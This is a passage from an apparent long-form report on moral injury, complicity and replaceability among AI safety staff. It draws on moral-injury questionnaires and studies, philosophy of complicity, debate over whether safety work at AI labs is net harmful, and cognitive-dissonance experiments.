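Her averages are 5.0 for other people's wrongdoing, 4.75 for her own and 3.0 for betrayal. Kaplan and colleagues counted anyone who at least slightly agreed with one statement in a group as exposed to that kind of event, so she counts as exposed to all three.

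*Negative Posttrauma Cognitions Mediate the Association Between Morally Injurious Events and Trauma‐Related Psychopathology* (Held, Klassen and colleagues, 2017) reports results on the same scale from 121 veterans in an intensive programme for PTSD. The veterans averaged 3.73 for their own transgressions, a full point below the evaluator. This does not mean that she is worse off than they are, because respondents rate how strongly they agree that they did wrong. Someone who signed a form can give the same rating of 5 as someone who shot a civilian.

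Her betrayal score, by contrast, is too low. Her clearest grievance is one leader's broken promise, which would be enough for moral injury under Shay's definition. But the score averages her answer about leaders with her answers about two groups who never let her down, which gives 3.0, compared with 4.20 for the veterans in treatment. A colleague who signed the same form with a clear conscience could answer 1 to all four statements about his own conduct.

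None of the nine statements covers whether she can sleep, work or enjoy her friends. Among Held's veterans, the scores correlated at most 0.18 with the severity of PTSD and depression, although everyone in that group already had PTSD, which makes such links harder to detect. The cutoff for a "high" score can also be arbitrary. *Impact and Risk of Moral Injury Among Deployed Veterans* defines it as the top quarter of the sample, so about a quarter of the participants would have scored high however well they were.

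The Outcome Scale comes closer to what a clinician needs. Suppose a safety employee agrees with four of its statements: she blames herself, has lost trust in others, is disgusted by what happened and cannot be honest with other people. If she disagrees with the other ten, though not strongly, she scores 22 out of 56, about the same as the Americans who reported no morally injurious event. The scale also counts "I cannot be honest with other people" as a sign of shame, but she agrees with it because she signed a confidentiality agreement.

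Researchers have not agreed on a score that identifies a case of moral injury. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish veterans, gives 14 to 28 points as a rough guide to mild moral injury and cites an Australian sample in which scores of 37 or more were associated with impaired functioning. Both figures come with a warning to interpret them cautiously. Someone who answers "disagree" to every statement scores 14, which counts as mild. If the evaluator scored 45, a clinician would have good reason to talk to her, but would still have to find out whether the launch was the cause and how much her life had suffered.

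### How strong the links are

Williamson and colleagues pooled 13 studies with 6,373 participants, most of them military, with a few groups of journalists, teachers, police officers and vets. Exposure to a potentially morally injurious event had a correlation of 0.30 with PTSD symptoms, 0.23 with depression and 0.14 with suicidality. A correlation of 0.30 corresponds to about 60 of every 100 people with above-average exposure having above-average PTSD symptoms, compared with about 40 of every 100 with below-average exposure. The correlations for PTSD ranged from 0.02 to 0.65 across individual studies. All the studies of depression and suicidality were military, and twelve of the thirteen studies surveyed people only once.

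Far more people go through such an event than are impaired by it. Griffin, Maguen and colleagues (2025), in *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt*, surveyed 1,232 American combat veterans, health workers and first responders between July and September 2021. The participants came from a panel recruited at random from the population, which makes the sample better than most in this field. The survey used a newer questionnaire with a cut-off meant to separate ordinary distress from moral injury that impairs a person's life. About half of health workers report a potentially morally injurious event on this scale, but only 7.3 per cent of those in the survey scored above the cut-off, compared with 6.5 per cent of veterans and 4.1 per cent of first responders.

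Of the approximately 74 people who scored above the cut-off, two-thirds had had suicidal thoughts in the previous fortnight, compared with 9 per cent of other respondents. After allowing for PTSD, depression and personal characteristics, their estimated odds of suicidal thoughts were 3.4 times those of other respondents, and their odds of ever having attempted suicide were 6.2 times as high. The estimates are imprecise because the group was so small, and the second could lie anywhere from 2.9 to 13.4. Some of the attempts may have happened years before the event at work.

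Exhaustion complicates the findings on health workers. Gertler, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient, but for how long?*, surveyed 435 hospital and clinic staff in Florida every month for eight months from autumn 2020. Staff who were prone to stress had more symptoms overall, but these eased with time. Staff with a more positive temperament had fewer symptoms at first but got worse. Burnout, especially exhaustion, explained this pattern better than the other factors measured, including transgressions that staff had committed or witnessed. The researchers left out the betrayal statements to keep the survey short. Purcell, Bertenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Moral injury and mental health in healthcare workers*, linked moral injury at US veterans' hospitals to organisational culture and to working conditions that managers could change.

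The Israeli teachers are the closest of these groups to office workers. Kaplan and colleagues found that 41 per cent at least slightly agreed that authority figures they once trusted had betrayed them, and 27 per cent agreed with at least one statement about their own wrongdoing. They noted that these rates are comparable to those among combat soldiers. The similarity seems more likely to reflect the low bar of "slightly agree" than equal moral hazard in teaching and combat. The teachers' written comments also suggest this, since several of the complaints that the researchers classed as institutional betrayal were about low pay and lack of appreciation. These are real grievances, but they are much less serious than Shay's high-stakes situations.

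### Betrayal and one's own acts

Researchers have found some signs that betrayal and one's own transgressions lead to different troubles, but the pattern varies from study to study. *Moral injury and peri- and post-military suicide attempts among post-9/11 veterans* (Maguen, Griffin and colleagues, 2023) analysed a nationally representative survey of 14,057 American veterans, with a response rate of 40 per cent. Men who reported transgressions of their own were 50 per cent more likely than other men to have attempted suicide while serving, and twice as likely after leaving. Men who felt betrayed were nearly twice as likely to have attempted suicide while serving, but the difference faded after they left. Women who felt betrayed were over 50 per cent more likely to have attempted suicide in both periods, while their own transgressions made no significant difference. These comparisons adjust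 for current mental health, childhood adversity and suicidal behaviour before enlisting.

*The National Health and Resilience in Veterans Study*, another national survey, found a different pattern. Combat veterans' own transgressions were associated with current mental disorders and suicidal thoughts, while betrayal was associated with suicide attempts after deployment.

The kind of event behind the injury also matters. In *Mechanisms of Moral Injury Following Military Sexual Trauma and Combat*, Frankfurt, DeBeer and colleagues (2018) followed 310 veterans for 16 months. Betrayal helped to explain why those who had suffered sexual assault or harassment in the military had more PTSD and depression, and perpetration helped to explain the link between combat and these symptoms. Both effects were small. Because the researchers measured betrayal, perpetration and symptoms at the same follow-up,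 the study cannot show which came first.

Among the teachers, betrayal was directly linked to depression, anxiety and burnout. Transgressions they committed or witnessed were linked to these problems only through shame and guilt, and the link was weak. This fits the idea that a leader's betrayal can harm people who don't blame themselves for anything. If this result held up, it would be the most useful one for AI companies, because the evaluator's strongest complaint is about her head of research.

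The two kinds of event are hard to separate, though, because the same people tend to report both. Betrayal and perpetration correlated at 0.59 among the veterans Frankfurt studied. On the Outcome Scale, shame and trust scores correlated at 0.85 in the American sample, so Litz and colleagues suggested that only the total score may be meaningful for people with many such experiences.

### Treatment

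Randomised trials, which assign people by chance to a treatment or an alternative, are the best way to find out whether a treatment works. In 2018 Williamson and colleagues were still calling for trials of treatments for people who had been through morally injurious events. Clinicians had already designed therapies for moral injury by 2022, when Litz and his co-authors called this "cart before horse" because nobody could show that a therapy worked without an agreed measure of what it was supposed to improve. Litz noted that trials had still not shown this by 2025, so it is only an inference that a therapy which reduces a veteran's PTSD or guilt also helps with moral injury. A trial using the Outcome Scale would need a comparison group and many patients, because one person's score can change by nine points in a week without treatment. Safety staff would face a further problem, because soldiers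 usually start therapy after the war, whereas an evaluator would go back to work on the next launch.

### What carries over to AI staff

The questionnaires can be used with AI safety staff after a few changes of wording. The broad finding that many people go through morally troubling events at work but few are seriously impaired probably applies to them too. The betrayal results may well apply also, since they appear in schools as well as in armies. But the 7.3 per cent figure for health workers can't be applied to alignment researchers, who have different jobs, incomes and reasons for worrying.

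The most important difference is that many soldiers and health workers saw people die, while safety staff estimate risks. In the American sample for the Outcome Scale, 82 per cent of respondents' worst events involved actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Some of their suffering may come from that horror rather than from a moral violation. But respondents whose worst event involved none of these were as likely as the others to screen positive for PTSD symptoms. This suggests that a moral violation can do harm on its own, though most of these respondents had also been in combat, and their other experiences may have contributed.

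An estimated risk can also change, unlike a past event such as a nurse watching a patient die for lack of a ventilator. If the evaluator's long tests finish in the spring and find nothing alarming, she may decide that signing was not so bad, and her rating for acting against her moral code might drop from 4 to 2 without any therapy. If they find something frightening, it could rise to 6. Her answers would depend on the latest evidence about the model, so the date of the survey would matter a great deal.

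Self-selection would be worse at an AI company than in most of these studies. Kaplan and colleagues recruited teachers through WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and acknowledged that teachers without distress may have been underrepresented. A survey link on a forum for alignment researchers would attract people with strong views about their employers. Others would stay away for fear of breaching confidentiality or being identified, and that fear would be reasonable because the numbers are so small. If a company had 200 safety staff and moral injury were as common as in Griffin's sample, 12 of them would have it, and about five of those would respond at Maguen's response rate.

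Surveying people only once creates two more problems. People who already fear that AI will cause a catastrophe are more likely to apply for safety jobs, so safety staff could be more anxious than other engineers even if the work did them no harm. The employees who suffer most may resign before the survey. The teachers who felt betrayed were more eager to leave the profession. Griffin and colleagues partly avoided the second problem by including former workers, and about a quarter of their health workers had retired.

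A better study would survey safety staff when they are hired, before and after each major launch, and for a year or two after they leave. It would compare them with engineers at the same company who do not work on safety, and ask both groups about exhaustion and fear of AI as well as moral injury. An outside body would have to keep the responses, since few employees would tell their company that they think it is endangering the public and that they blame themselves for helping.

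## Arguments over complicity and replaceability

A questionnaire can show that an evaluator blames herself, but not whether she should. That depends on whether she shares responsibility for what her company does, and whether it matters that a colleague would have signed off if she had refused. Philosophers have debated both questions for decades, mostly using examples of bomber crews, chemists, aid workers and shoppers.

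Employees can be complicit only if their company is doing something wrong. If the race argument is sound, a careful company does nothing wrong by training dangerous models, and its safety staff have no blame to share. The question of complicity arises for an employee who at least partly rejects that argument and thinks the company has no right to take the risk it is taking with other people's lives.

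### Taking part

Most people assume that they are responsible for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have prevented it. In a talk described in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the philosopher Christopher Kutz started from a problem with this assumption, that a group can do very serious harm even though each member can truthfully say the outcome did not depend on him. The introduction to his book *Complicity* (2000) mentions firing squads in which one soldier, but nobody knows which, has a blank cartridge, so each soldier can tell himself that he may not have killed.

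Kutz's answer is the Complicity Principle, which Lawford-Smith quotes and criticises in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* Under it, a person is accountable for what others do when he intentionally takes part in their wrongdoing, "independently of the actual difference I make". Kutz drew on the testimony of people involved in bombing Dresden, who felt accountable for what they had done together, however little each had contributed. Under the principle, the blank cartridge excuses no one in the firing squad, since every member intended to take part in the execution.

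The evaluator who signed after nine days of testing could say that her signature changed nothing. Under Kutz's principle that is irrelevant, because what counts is whether she meant to do her part in the release. She did if the group's purpose was to release a model, but if it was to release a barely tested one, she might reply that she never shared that purpose and was there to prevent such a release. The principle gives no firm answer until someone settles how to describe what the group was doing.

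Lawford-Smith rejected the principle for shoppers who buy sweatshop clothes, because the injustice belongs to the manufacturers and shoppers aren't a group with a purpose. The principle fits employees much better, since a company does have plans and its staff carry them out. Her other objection, which does apply to employees, is that Kutz also seems to hold everyone in a group accountable for what each member does on its behalf. She imagines a man who clears a park for his workmates' rugby game by kicking over strangers' picnics, and finds it implausible that the workmates share the blame. On this reading of Kutz, an alignment researcher would answer for a salesman's lie to a customer.

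The legal philosopher John Gardner went further, arguing in *Complicity and causality* that nobody can be implicated in another person's wrong without making a difference to it. If he is right, the evaluator has a defence, provided her signature made no difference. Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, offer a way to keep part of Kutz's view by separating how much of a group's harm a member answers for from how blameworthy she is. Shared intentions, influence over one another and common knowledge increase how much she answers for, but how blameworthy she is remains mostly within her own control. An evaluator on a close team whose members all knew about the nine days might therefore answer for a great deal of harm but be only slightly to blame.

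### Complicity by degrees

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, was once giving a medical talk in a poor country at war when a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when he raped. She said yes, and then wondered whether she had become complicit in the rapes. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of her book with the philosopher Robert Goodin, recounts this story, which opens the book.

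In a later précis, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin define complicity as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. People who carry out a wrong together do something worse, and each bears full responsibility for it. Someone whose involvement has no effect, such as a person who pardons a wrong wholly in the past, falls short of complicity. A person can be complicit if her act helped, or could have helped, to bring the wrong about, even if she doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in his action. According to *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2013), she need only have known that she was contributing to a wrong, or have been at fault for not finding out when she could have.

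Silence about a past wrong can also contribute to later ones, because it may make the wrongdoer confident that people will look away again. If the evaluator said nothing after the hurried spring launch, and the head of research took that as a sign that he could cut the autumn tests, her silence contributed to the nine days.

Lepora and Goodin then give a formula for how much blame attaches to the act:

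**pro tanto blameworthiness = function of (badness, responsibility, contribution, shared purpose)**

"Pro tanto" means "as far as this goes", before anyone weighs the good that the act also did. The four terms are:

- **Badness** is how bad the main wrong is, whatever one thinks of the person who committed it.
- **Responsibility** depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing and knew that the main act was wrong. If any of these is wholly missing, responsibility is zero, and so is blame.
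- **Contribution** combines six things: how central the act was, how close to the wrong, how hard to undo, how often repeated, what part the contributor had in the planning, and how far she and the wrongdoer responded to each other. Lepora and Goodin suggest a weighted average between 0 and 100.
- **Shared purpose** is how far she wants what the wrongdoer wants, how strongly, and how much it guides what she does.

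*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, gives the formula for blame as (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose). Shared purpose adds to the blame, but a contributor who hates the plan can still be heavily to blame.

### Scoring a researcher and an engineer

Suppose a company's leaders decide to train a stronger model at a reckless pace, and two employees contribute. One is a safety researcher whose methods make the model reliable enough to sell. The other is a pretraining engineer, who works on the first and longest stage of training. The numbers in this example are invented, and the six parts of contribution have equal weight.

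| | Safety researcher | Pretraining engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 10 | 40 |
| Closeness to the wrong | 30 | 90 |
| Difficulty of undoing it | 50 | 70 |
| Repetition | 80 | 80 |
| Part in the planning | 10 | 30 |
| Responsiveness | 30 | 50 |
| **Contribution (average)** | **35** | **60** |
| Badness (0 to 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Responsibility (0 to 1) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Shared purpose (0 to 100) | 5 | 30 |

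With contribution as a fraction, the researcher's blame is (0.9 × 80 × 0.35) + (0.9 × 5) = 25.2 + 4.5 = 29.7. The engineer's is (0.6 × 80 × 0.60) + (0.6 × 30) = 28.8 + 18 = 46.8. His blame is higher mainly because he wants to win the race. Their blame for contribution alone is nearly equal, even though he does far more to build the model, because she understands the danger better. The company hired her because she knows about the risk, and under this formula that knowledge also increases her share of the blame.

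The engineer's score of 0.6 is lenient. It is based on the assumption that he has heard the warnings but never thought them through, whereas Lepora and Goodin count what a person could and should have known. An engineer at a company that lists "catastrophic or existential risks" in its share prospectus can hardly claim that he had no way of knowing about them. If he also scores 0.9, his total rises to 70.2.

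The stakes matter even more. Brock (2016), in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, quotes Lepora and Goodin's case of a postman who delivers the Nazis' mail. His contribution is tiny, but they multiply it by the badness of the Holocaust, so his blame may still be high. If the company's wrong were a hundred times as bad, 8,000 on the same scale, the researcher would score 2,524.5 and the engineer 2,898, so their different purposes would make little difference to their scores. For employees who believe that their company may kill everyone, this means that the more seriously they take the danger, the less their reluctance counts in their favour.

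Whether an employee is an accomplice also depends on which act is the wrong. If it is the leaders' decision to hurry, the engineer and the researcher are both accomplices. If it is training the model, the engineer is a joint author because he carries it out, and the formula for accomplices doesn't apply to him. The researcher is an accomplice in either case, unless she trains the models herself.

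Blame of this kind does not mean that she ought to have refused. In the Rwandan refugee camps of the mid-1990s, aid agencies fed and treated people under the control of militias that had committed genocide, and the militias took a share of the supplies and hid behind the refugees. Lepora and Goodin judged that the agencies were complicit, but that medical help was still right at the height of a cholera epidemic. Elsewhere they thought an agency should stay away if the harm overwhelmed the good. Their reviewer noted that some readers would find this too consequentialist, or too willing to judge acts by results. The book deliberately sets a low threshold for complicity, so that people notice early that they have "a case to answer". Someone deciding whether to sign needs a justification, and an excuse that would clear her of blame afterwards does not help her decide, as the reviewer of Gregory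 Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* observes.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Replaceability is one way to justify taking a harmful job. Bernard Williams invented the best-known case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and jobs are scarce. His wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, and the older chemist isn't keen on them either. But the research will continue regardless, and if George refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will pursue it more zealously.

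If only outcomes count, George should probably take the job, since his family gains and the weapons are developed more slowly. Williams thought this reasoning was badly flawed because it makes George's choice depend on how eager the other chemist is, and it treats George's opposition to these weapons as one more preference that must give way whenever overriding it produces a better total outcome. He argued that George would lose his integrity, meaning the connection between what a person does and the convictions on which he has built his life.

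A pretraining engineer who fears the models he builds is in nearly the same position as George. A safety researcher differs because she believes in the work itself. Her position is closer to the one George would be in if the laboratory had hired him to design gas masks. He might accept gladly and only later notice that an army with good masks is more willing to use gas.

Jonathan Glover took the other side, with reservations, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He noted that somebody could always be found to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber, so the replaceability argument seems to excuse almost anything. Yet he thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences would find it hard to refute. The common reply, "What if everyone did that?", fails once the act is fully described. Everyone would be taking such a job when an equally good candidate would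 otherwise take it, and that would change nothing either.

Many people who say that their act makes no difference mean that it makes a small difference. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each eating a plate of a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The next week, troubled by conscience, each takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit has harmed any villager noticeably, but the villagers have again lost all their lunches. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. By the same reasoning, if a thousand employees at an AI company each bring the next model forward by an hour, together they bring it forward by about six weeks, and each is responsible for an hour of that.

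Glover's main reply to the chemist concerns side effects. A principled refusal slightly improves the moral climate among scientists, and it leaves the chemist free to criticise the work without looking like a hypocrite. The chemist could do more useful research elsewhere, which the other candidate probably wouldn't have chosen. If he takes the job meaning to work as slowly as he can without getting fired, he must deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. He may also feel a self-disgust that no argument removes. Glover took this seriously because he thought people need some self-respect to behave well at all.

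Glover also admitted that side effects sometimes favour taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may do more good by accepting it. Turning it down just to keep his own hands clean would then be possessive about his virtue. Glover compared this attitude with that of the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire by an onion. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away because it is her onion, and it breaks.

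Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* attributes the appeal of the replaceability argument to wishful thinking combined with self-interest, since people use it when they have something to gain. A researcher with unvested shares therefore has good reason to check her reasoning twice, though it could still be sound. A post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre criticized William MacAskill, a founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, for mentioning the harm done by speculating on wheat without treating it as a reason to choose a less harmful career, presumably because somebody else would have speculated anyway.

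80,000 Hours is more cautious than its critics suggest. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises people by default to avoid careers whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even if the benefits seem greater. Such a job can damage a person's reputation, character and motivation, and make it more acceptable for others to take similar jobs. People also tend to overestimate the good they will do, especially when they stand to gain money or status. The charity allows exceptions when the good greatly exceeds the harm, as with Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used them to save about 1,200 Jewish workers. As a rough impression of what philosophers think, it suggests a ratio of about 100 to 1, with 10 to 1 enough for people who care mostly about results and over 1,000 to 1 for people with stricter views. If the harm is a side effect rather than the means to the good, 2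 to 1 or 5 to 1 may be enough.

### A break-even sum

For example, suppose that a safety researcher's work over her career lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a million, but also makes the company's models easier to sell, which makes very powerful AI arrive sooner. Also suppose that each year sooner it arrives adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, because governments and researchers have less time to prepare.

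She breaks even when the risk she adds equals the risk she removes. One in a million divided by one in a hundred per year is one ten-thousandth of a year, or about 53 minutes. If she speeds up development by more than that, she increases the danger overall.

Say that she speeds it by 30 minutes. With 8 billion people alive, her research prevents 8,000 deaths on average and her haste causes about 4,570, so she saves some 3,430 lives. But the ratio of good to harm is only 1.75, and the stricter standards leave her much less room:

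| Good must exceed harm by a factor of | Most she may speed up development |
|---|---|
| 1 (only the total matters) | 53 minutes |
| 2 to 5 (harm as a side effect) | 26 to 11 minutes |
| 10 | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 32 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3 seconds |

Nobody can measure a researcher's effect on AI progress to within a year, let alone 32 seconds. The result depends just as much on how much danger haste is assumed to add. If a year of haste adds only a tenth of a percentage point, she breaks even at nearly nine hours, and if it adds five points, at about ten and a half minutes. Some people think that haste by a careful company lowers the danger by discouraging reckless rivals from entering the field, in which case there is no break-even point. The calculation helps show which assumption a disagreement depends on, but it is a poor guide to whether to take the job.

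Replaceability changes the sum less than people expect. Suppose her replacement would be four-fifths as good at everything, making the model both safer and more saleable by four-fifths as much. By taking the job she then adds only a fifth of the benefit and a fifth of the harm, so she saves about 690 lives and the ratio is still 1.75. A replacement who is equally worse at everything makes her net effect smaller but can't turn a bad job into a good one. That happens only if the two differ in kind, for instance if he would hasten development by the same 30 minutes but care less about safety. Her presence then adds benefit and no harm. A replaceable employee has to claim such a difference for herself, and the claim is easy to believe but hard to check.

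A consequentialist accepts the sum and acts on it, as Glover would after adding the side effects. But the Petrie-Flom Center (2013), a health-law centre at Harvard, described the common view that causing a harm is more wrong than bringing an equal benefit is right, so it would be wrong for a bomber to kill 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101. On that view, 3,430 lives may not be enough to justify the harm.

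The comparison with the bomber is not quite fair to her, because his victims and the people he saves are different people. In her case, everyone alive bears the added risk and benefits from the reduction, so each person's chance of survival rises slightly. Someone who thinks mainly about rights and consent could accept her calculation because everyone affected would have reason to agree to it. That person would still object if nobody had asked the people affected, or if her estimate was wishful thinking.

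Under Kutz's principle, the sum may show that she should take the job, but it doesn't affect her accountability for what the company does with her help. Lepora and Goodin accept the sum as a way to decide what to do, but they regard her contribution as a wrong that remains even when the benefits outweigh it. Williams objects that the sum leaves out who performs the act. In a survey of professional philosophers that 80,000 Hours reproduces, 24 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism and 26 per cent towards deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. The survey offers a little guidance to a researcher who doesn't know which of these theories is right.

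### Guilt after choosing rightly

Even if the researcher's calculation is correct, she may feel guilty after taking the job, and two philosophers have explained why this could be reasonable. In "Moral Luck", Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. His friends rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, but they would think it strange if he agreed too quickly, because he is the one who did it and a bystander's sorrow would be the wrong response. Williams called what the driver feels agent-regret. It often comes with a wish to make amends, even though he has no careless driving to apologise for.

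Michael Walzer's "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973) describes a politician who believes that torture is always wrong but orders it anyway. He has captured a rebel leader who knows where bombs are about to go off in the city's apartment buildings, and he wants to save the people inside. Walzer thought that the politician might be right to do so and would still be guilty. He also thought that the politician's guilt shows others he has morals, and that a politician who felt no guilt would be worse.

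An evaluator who tested a model thoroughly, approved it in good faith and then learned that it had helped someone poison a reservoir would have reason to feel agent-regret. The idea of dirty hands fits a researcher who thinks her company has no right to gamble with people's lives, but works there because the gamble would be worse without her. Her guilt begins on her first day, whether or not a disaster follows. Walzer also worried that the politician's guilt may have no consequences for him, since nobody is there to punish him, and preferred the assassins in a play by Albert Camus who accept execution as punishment for killing. The researcher receives a salary and shares, so other people can more easily doubt that she feels guilty.

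Glover's paper contains the reply to both. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty for lying in bed on a Sunday, and he is right to ignore the guilt. Feelings like this can come from habit or from a simple rule that doesn't fit the case, so the researcher's guilt doesn't show that she chose wrongly. Glover could add that we may admire people who can't bring themselves to do a terrible thing and still think they should have done it. If he is right, a colleague who tells her she did nothing wrong may be correct but not help her much.

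### The case that inside safety work is harmful

Everything so far has assumed that safety work does more good than harm and looked at the price. Remmelt Ellen denies the assumption. In a 2024 post, *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Ellen gave four reasons why such work at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic is harmful on average. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.)

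The first reason is complexity. Safety researchers look for general ways to contain AI systems while engineers in the same company keep making them more complicated and connecting them to more of the outside world, so the researchers never catch up. If that is true, the research is as futile at a university as at a company, which is a reason to work on slowing AI down instead. Ellen needs the other three reasons to show that work inside a company does harm.

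The next argument is that safety work also advances capabilities. Methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and findings about dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. The claim about products is well supported, since OpenAI's job advertisements describe safety work as a condition of releasing models. But a useful product does not automatically bring catastrophe nearer, and 80,000 Hours has argued that much of the work that makes models more useful probably adds no danger. Ellen fairly asked what that claim was based on, but gave no estimate for the opposite claim. The argument depends on whether safety work brings catastrophe nearer by five minutes or five weeks, and neither side has shown which.

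A third concern is that competitive pressure can lead managers to move a researcher to work she never signed up for, and she must then comply or lose her job. Ellen pointed to DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic's pitch to investors for a model ten times as capable. All three show companies changing course for commercial reasons. The only example of staff being moved was a third-hand report, which Ellen could not confirm, that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers help prepare Gemini for release. A researcher could take the job and plan to resign if she is moved, but this works only if she notices the change and still objects to it. Ellen doubts that people working long hours among well-paid colleagues can still judge their situation clearly.

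The last reason, safety-washing, bears most directly on complicity. A company that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers, whether or not the research succeeds. A gifted, sincere researcher improves the company's image more than a cynical one does. This pattern fits Lepora and Goodin's account, in which mere closeness to a wrongdoer becomes complicity when it encourages him by signalling approval and the person could have known that it would.

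### The replies

80,000 Hours told Ellen that it disagreed, and that for some of its readers a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best next step. Its advice also calls for "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Ellen replied that people who clicked through from the charity's job board to an Anthropic vacancy might never see that advice, so the warning should appear next to the button they click.

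The fullest defence came from a commenter on Ellen's post, who argued that the companies may well build superintelligence with or without people who worry about it. If one of those people declines a job, someone less skilled and less concerned will take it, and the safety-washing will continue, only slightly less well. People who work together also tend to converge in their beliefs, so a persuasive colleague who keeps saying that AI could kill everyone may change what others at the company believe. The commenter would even encourage worried people to take capabilities jobs, because an engineer's fears are harder to dismiss than a safety specialist's.

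Convergence is the weak step in the argument because it can work in both directions. A handful of worried people among thousands of confident ones may become confident themselves, and 80,000 Hours lists this effect on character among its reasons to avoid harmful jobs. Worried engineers also make a company safer only if its leaders act on the worry. The evaluator's head of research knew about her concerns and still released the model on the Thursday. Even the commenter thought it was probably better still to get funding for safety research elsewhere.

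The replaceability step is stronger, but it applies better to one person's choice than to a movement's. When someone asked Ellen why it would be worse for people who care about safety to fill these posts, Ellen replied that looking only at individual decisions was too narrow. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations told people to stay away, a whole community might see that the work was harmful and start trying to restrict it. Ellen would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join. Ellen's argument is close to what Glover called a spiral, in which one person's choice affects how many others make the same choice.

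A mass resignation would leave the companies with almost no safety staff while they went on building. On the earlier invented figures, if a company employs 200 safety researchers and each lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.43 in a million after allowing for haste, together they lower it by about 86 in a million. A mass resignation that might bring in rules cutting the chance by a percentage point, or 10,000 in a million, would then be worth attempting if its odds of success were better than 0.86 per cent.

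That figure is too favourable to Ellen. The first few safety researchers at a company, who run the basic tests, surely do far more than the two-hundredth, so the whole team may be worth much more than the sum implies. If the team lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1,000 in a million, the resignation would need a 10 per cent chance of success. If it failed, the company would still be training the same models, with nobody checking whether they can help to make a pathogen.

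A researcher can't make her colleagues resign with her. If she leaves alone, the company replaces her and few outsiders hear of it. Glover thought a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter enormously, while most people's refusals would attract little notice. A well-known scientist may therefore have good reason to turn down a job that his unknown student would be right to take.

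## Experiments on how people justify their own conduct

A blunter version of Remmelt Ellen's doubt about the judgement of people inside AI companies is the charge that safety staff who stay took the job, found it uncomfortable, and adjusted their beliefs until the discomfort went away. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on this kind of self-justification since the 1950s, though not on AI staff. The results are weaker than the popular idea of cognitive dissonance suggests.

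### One dollar and twenty dollars

In the classic experiment, at Stanford University, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959, *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*) had 71 male students spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, then another half-hour turning square pegs. The tasks were deliberately dull. The experimenter then told some of the students that his usual assistant had not turned up, and offered them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant, a young woman in the waiting room, that the tasks had been fun. A control group told no lie. Afterwards an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

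The control group averaged −0.45 and the twenty-dollar group −0.05. Students who had lied for one dollar averaged +1.35, so they apparently came to believe some of what they had said.

Festinger's theory predicted this. A person feels dissonance when he knows two things about himself that don't fit together, here that the tasks bored him and that he called them fun. The total is a function of

**D / (D + C)**

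where D is the sum of everything that clashes with what he said and C is the sum of everything that fits with it, including the payment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clash counts for 4, one dollar for 1 and twenty dollars for 12. The poorly paid liar has 4/5, or 0.8, and the well-paid one has 4/16, or 0.25. The first has more dissonance to get rid of, and the easiest way is to decide that the pegs were quite interesting.

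Under dissonance theory, the AI company employee most likely to deceive themselves is a safety researcher who turned down a better offer elsewhere. A large grant of shares gives an employee a reason to stay without changing their beliefs, so an engineer who says "I'm here for the money" has little dissonance to reduce. Critics may not expect this, since they tend to suspect the richest employees of fooling themselves.

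Two details of the experiment limit what it shows. At the end, the experimenter told every student that most people found the tasks interesting, to make self-persuasion easier for anyone inclined to it. The race argument gives safety staff a similar ready-made reason. Festinger and Carlsmith also dropped eleven students from the analysis, which left twenty in each group. Five had seen through the set-up, but three had refused the job, two had told the woman the truth, and one had demanded her phone number so that he could explain later. People who won't lie for a dollar may be the least likely to change their minds, and seven of the eleven came from the one-dollar group.

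### Thirty-nine laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. In the usual design, students write an essay against their own opinion, for instance in favour of higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to begin. Students who felt free can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so the theory predicts that they will change their opinion more than the others. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists about a hundred of these studies, most with fewer than 25 people per condition.

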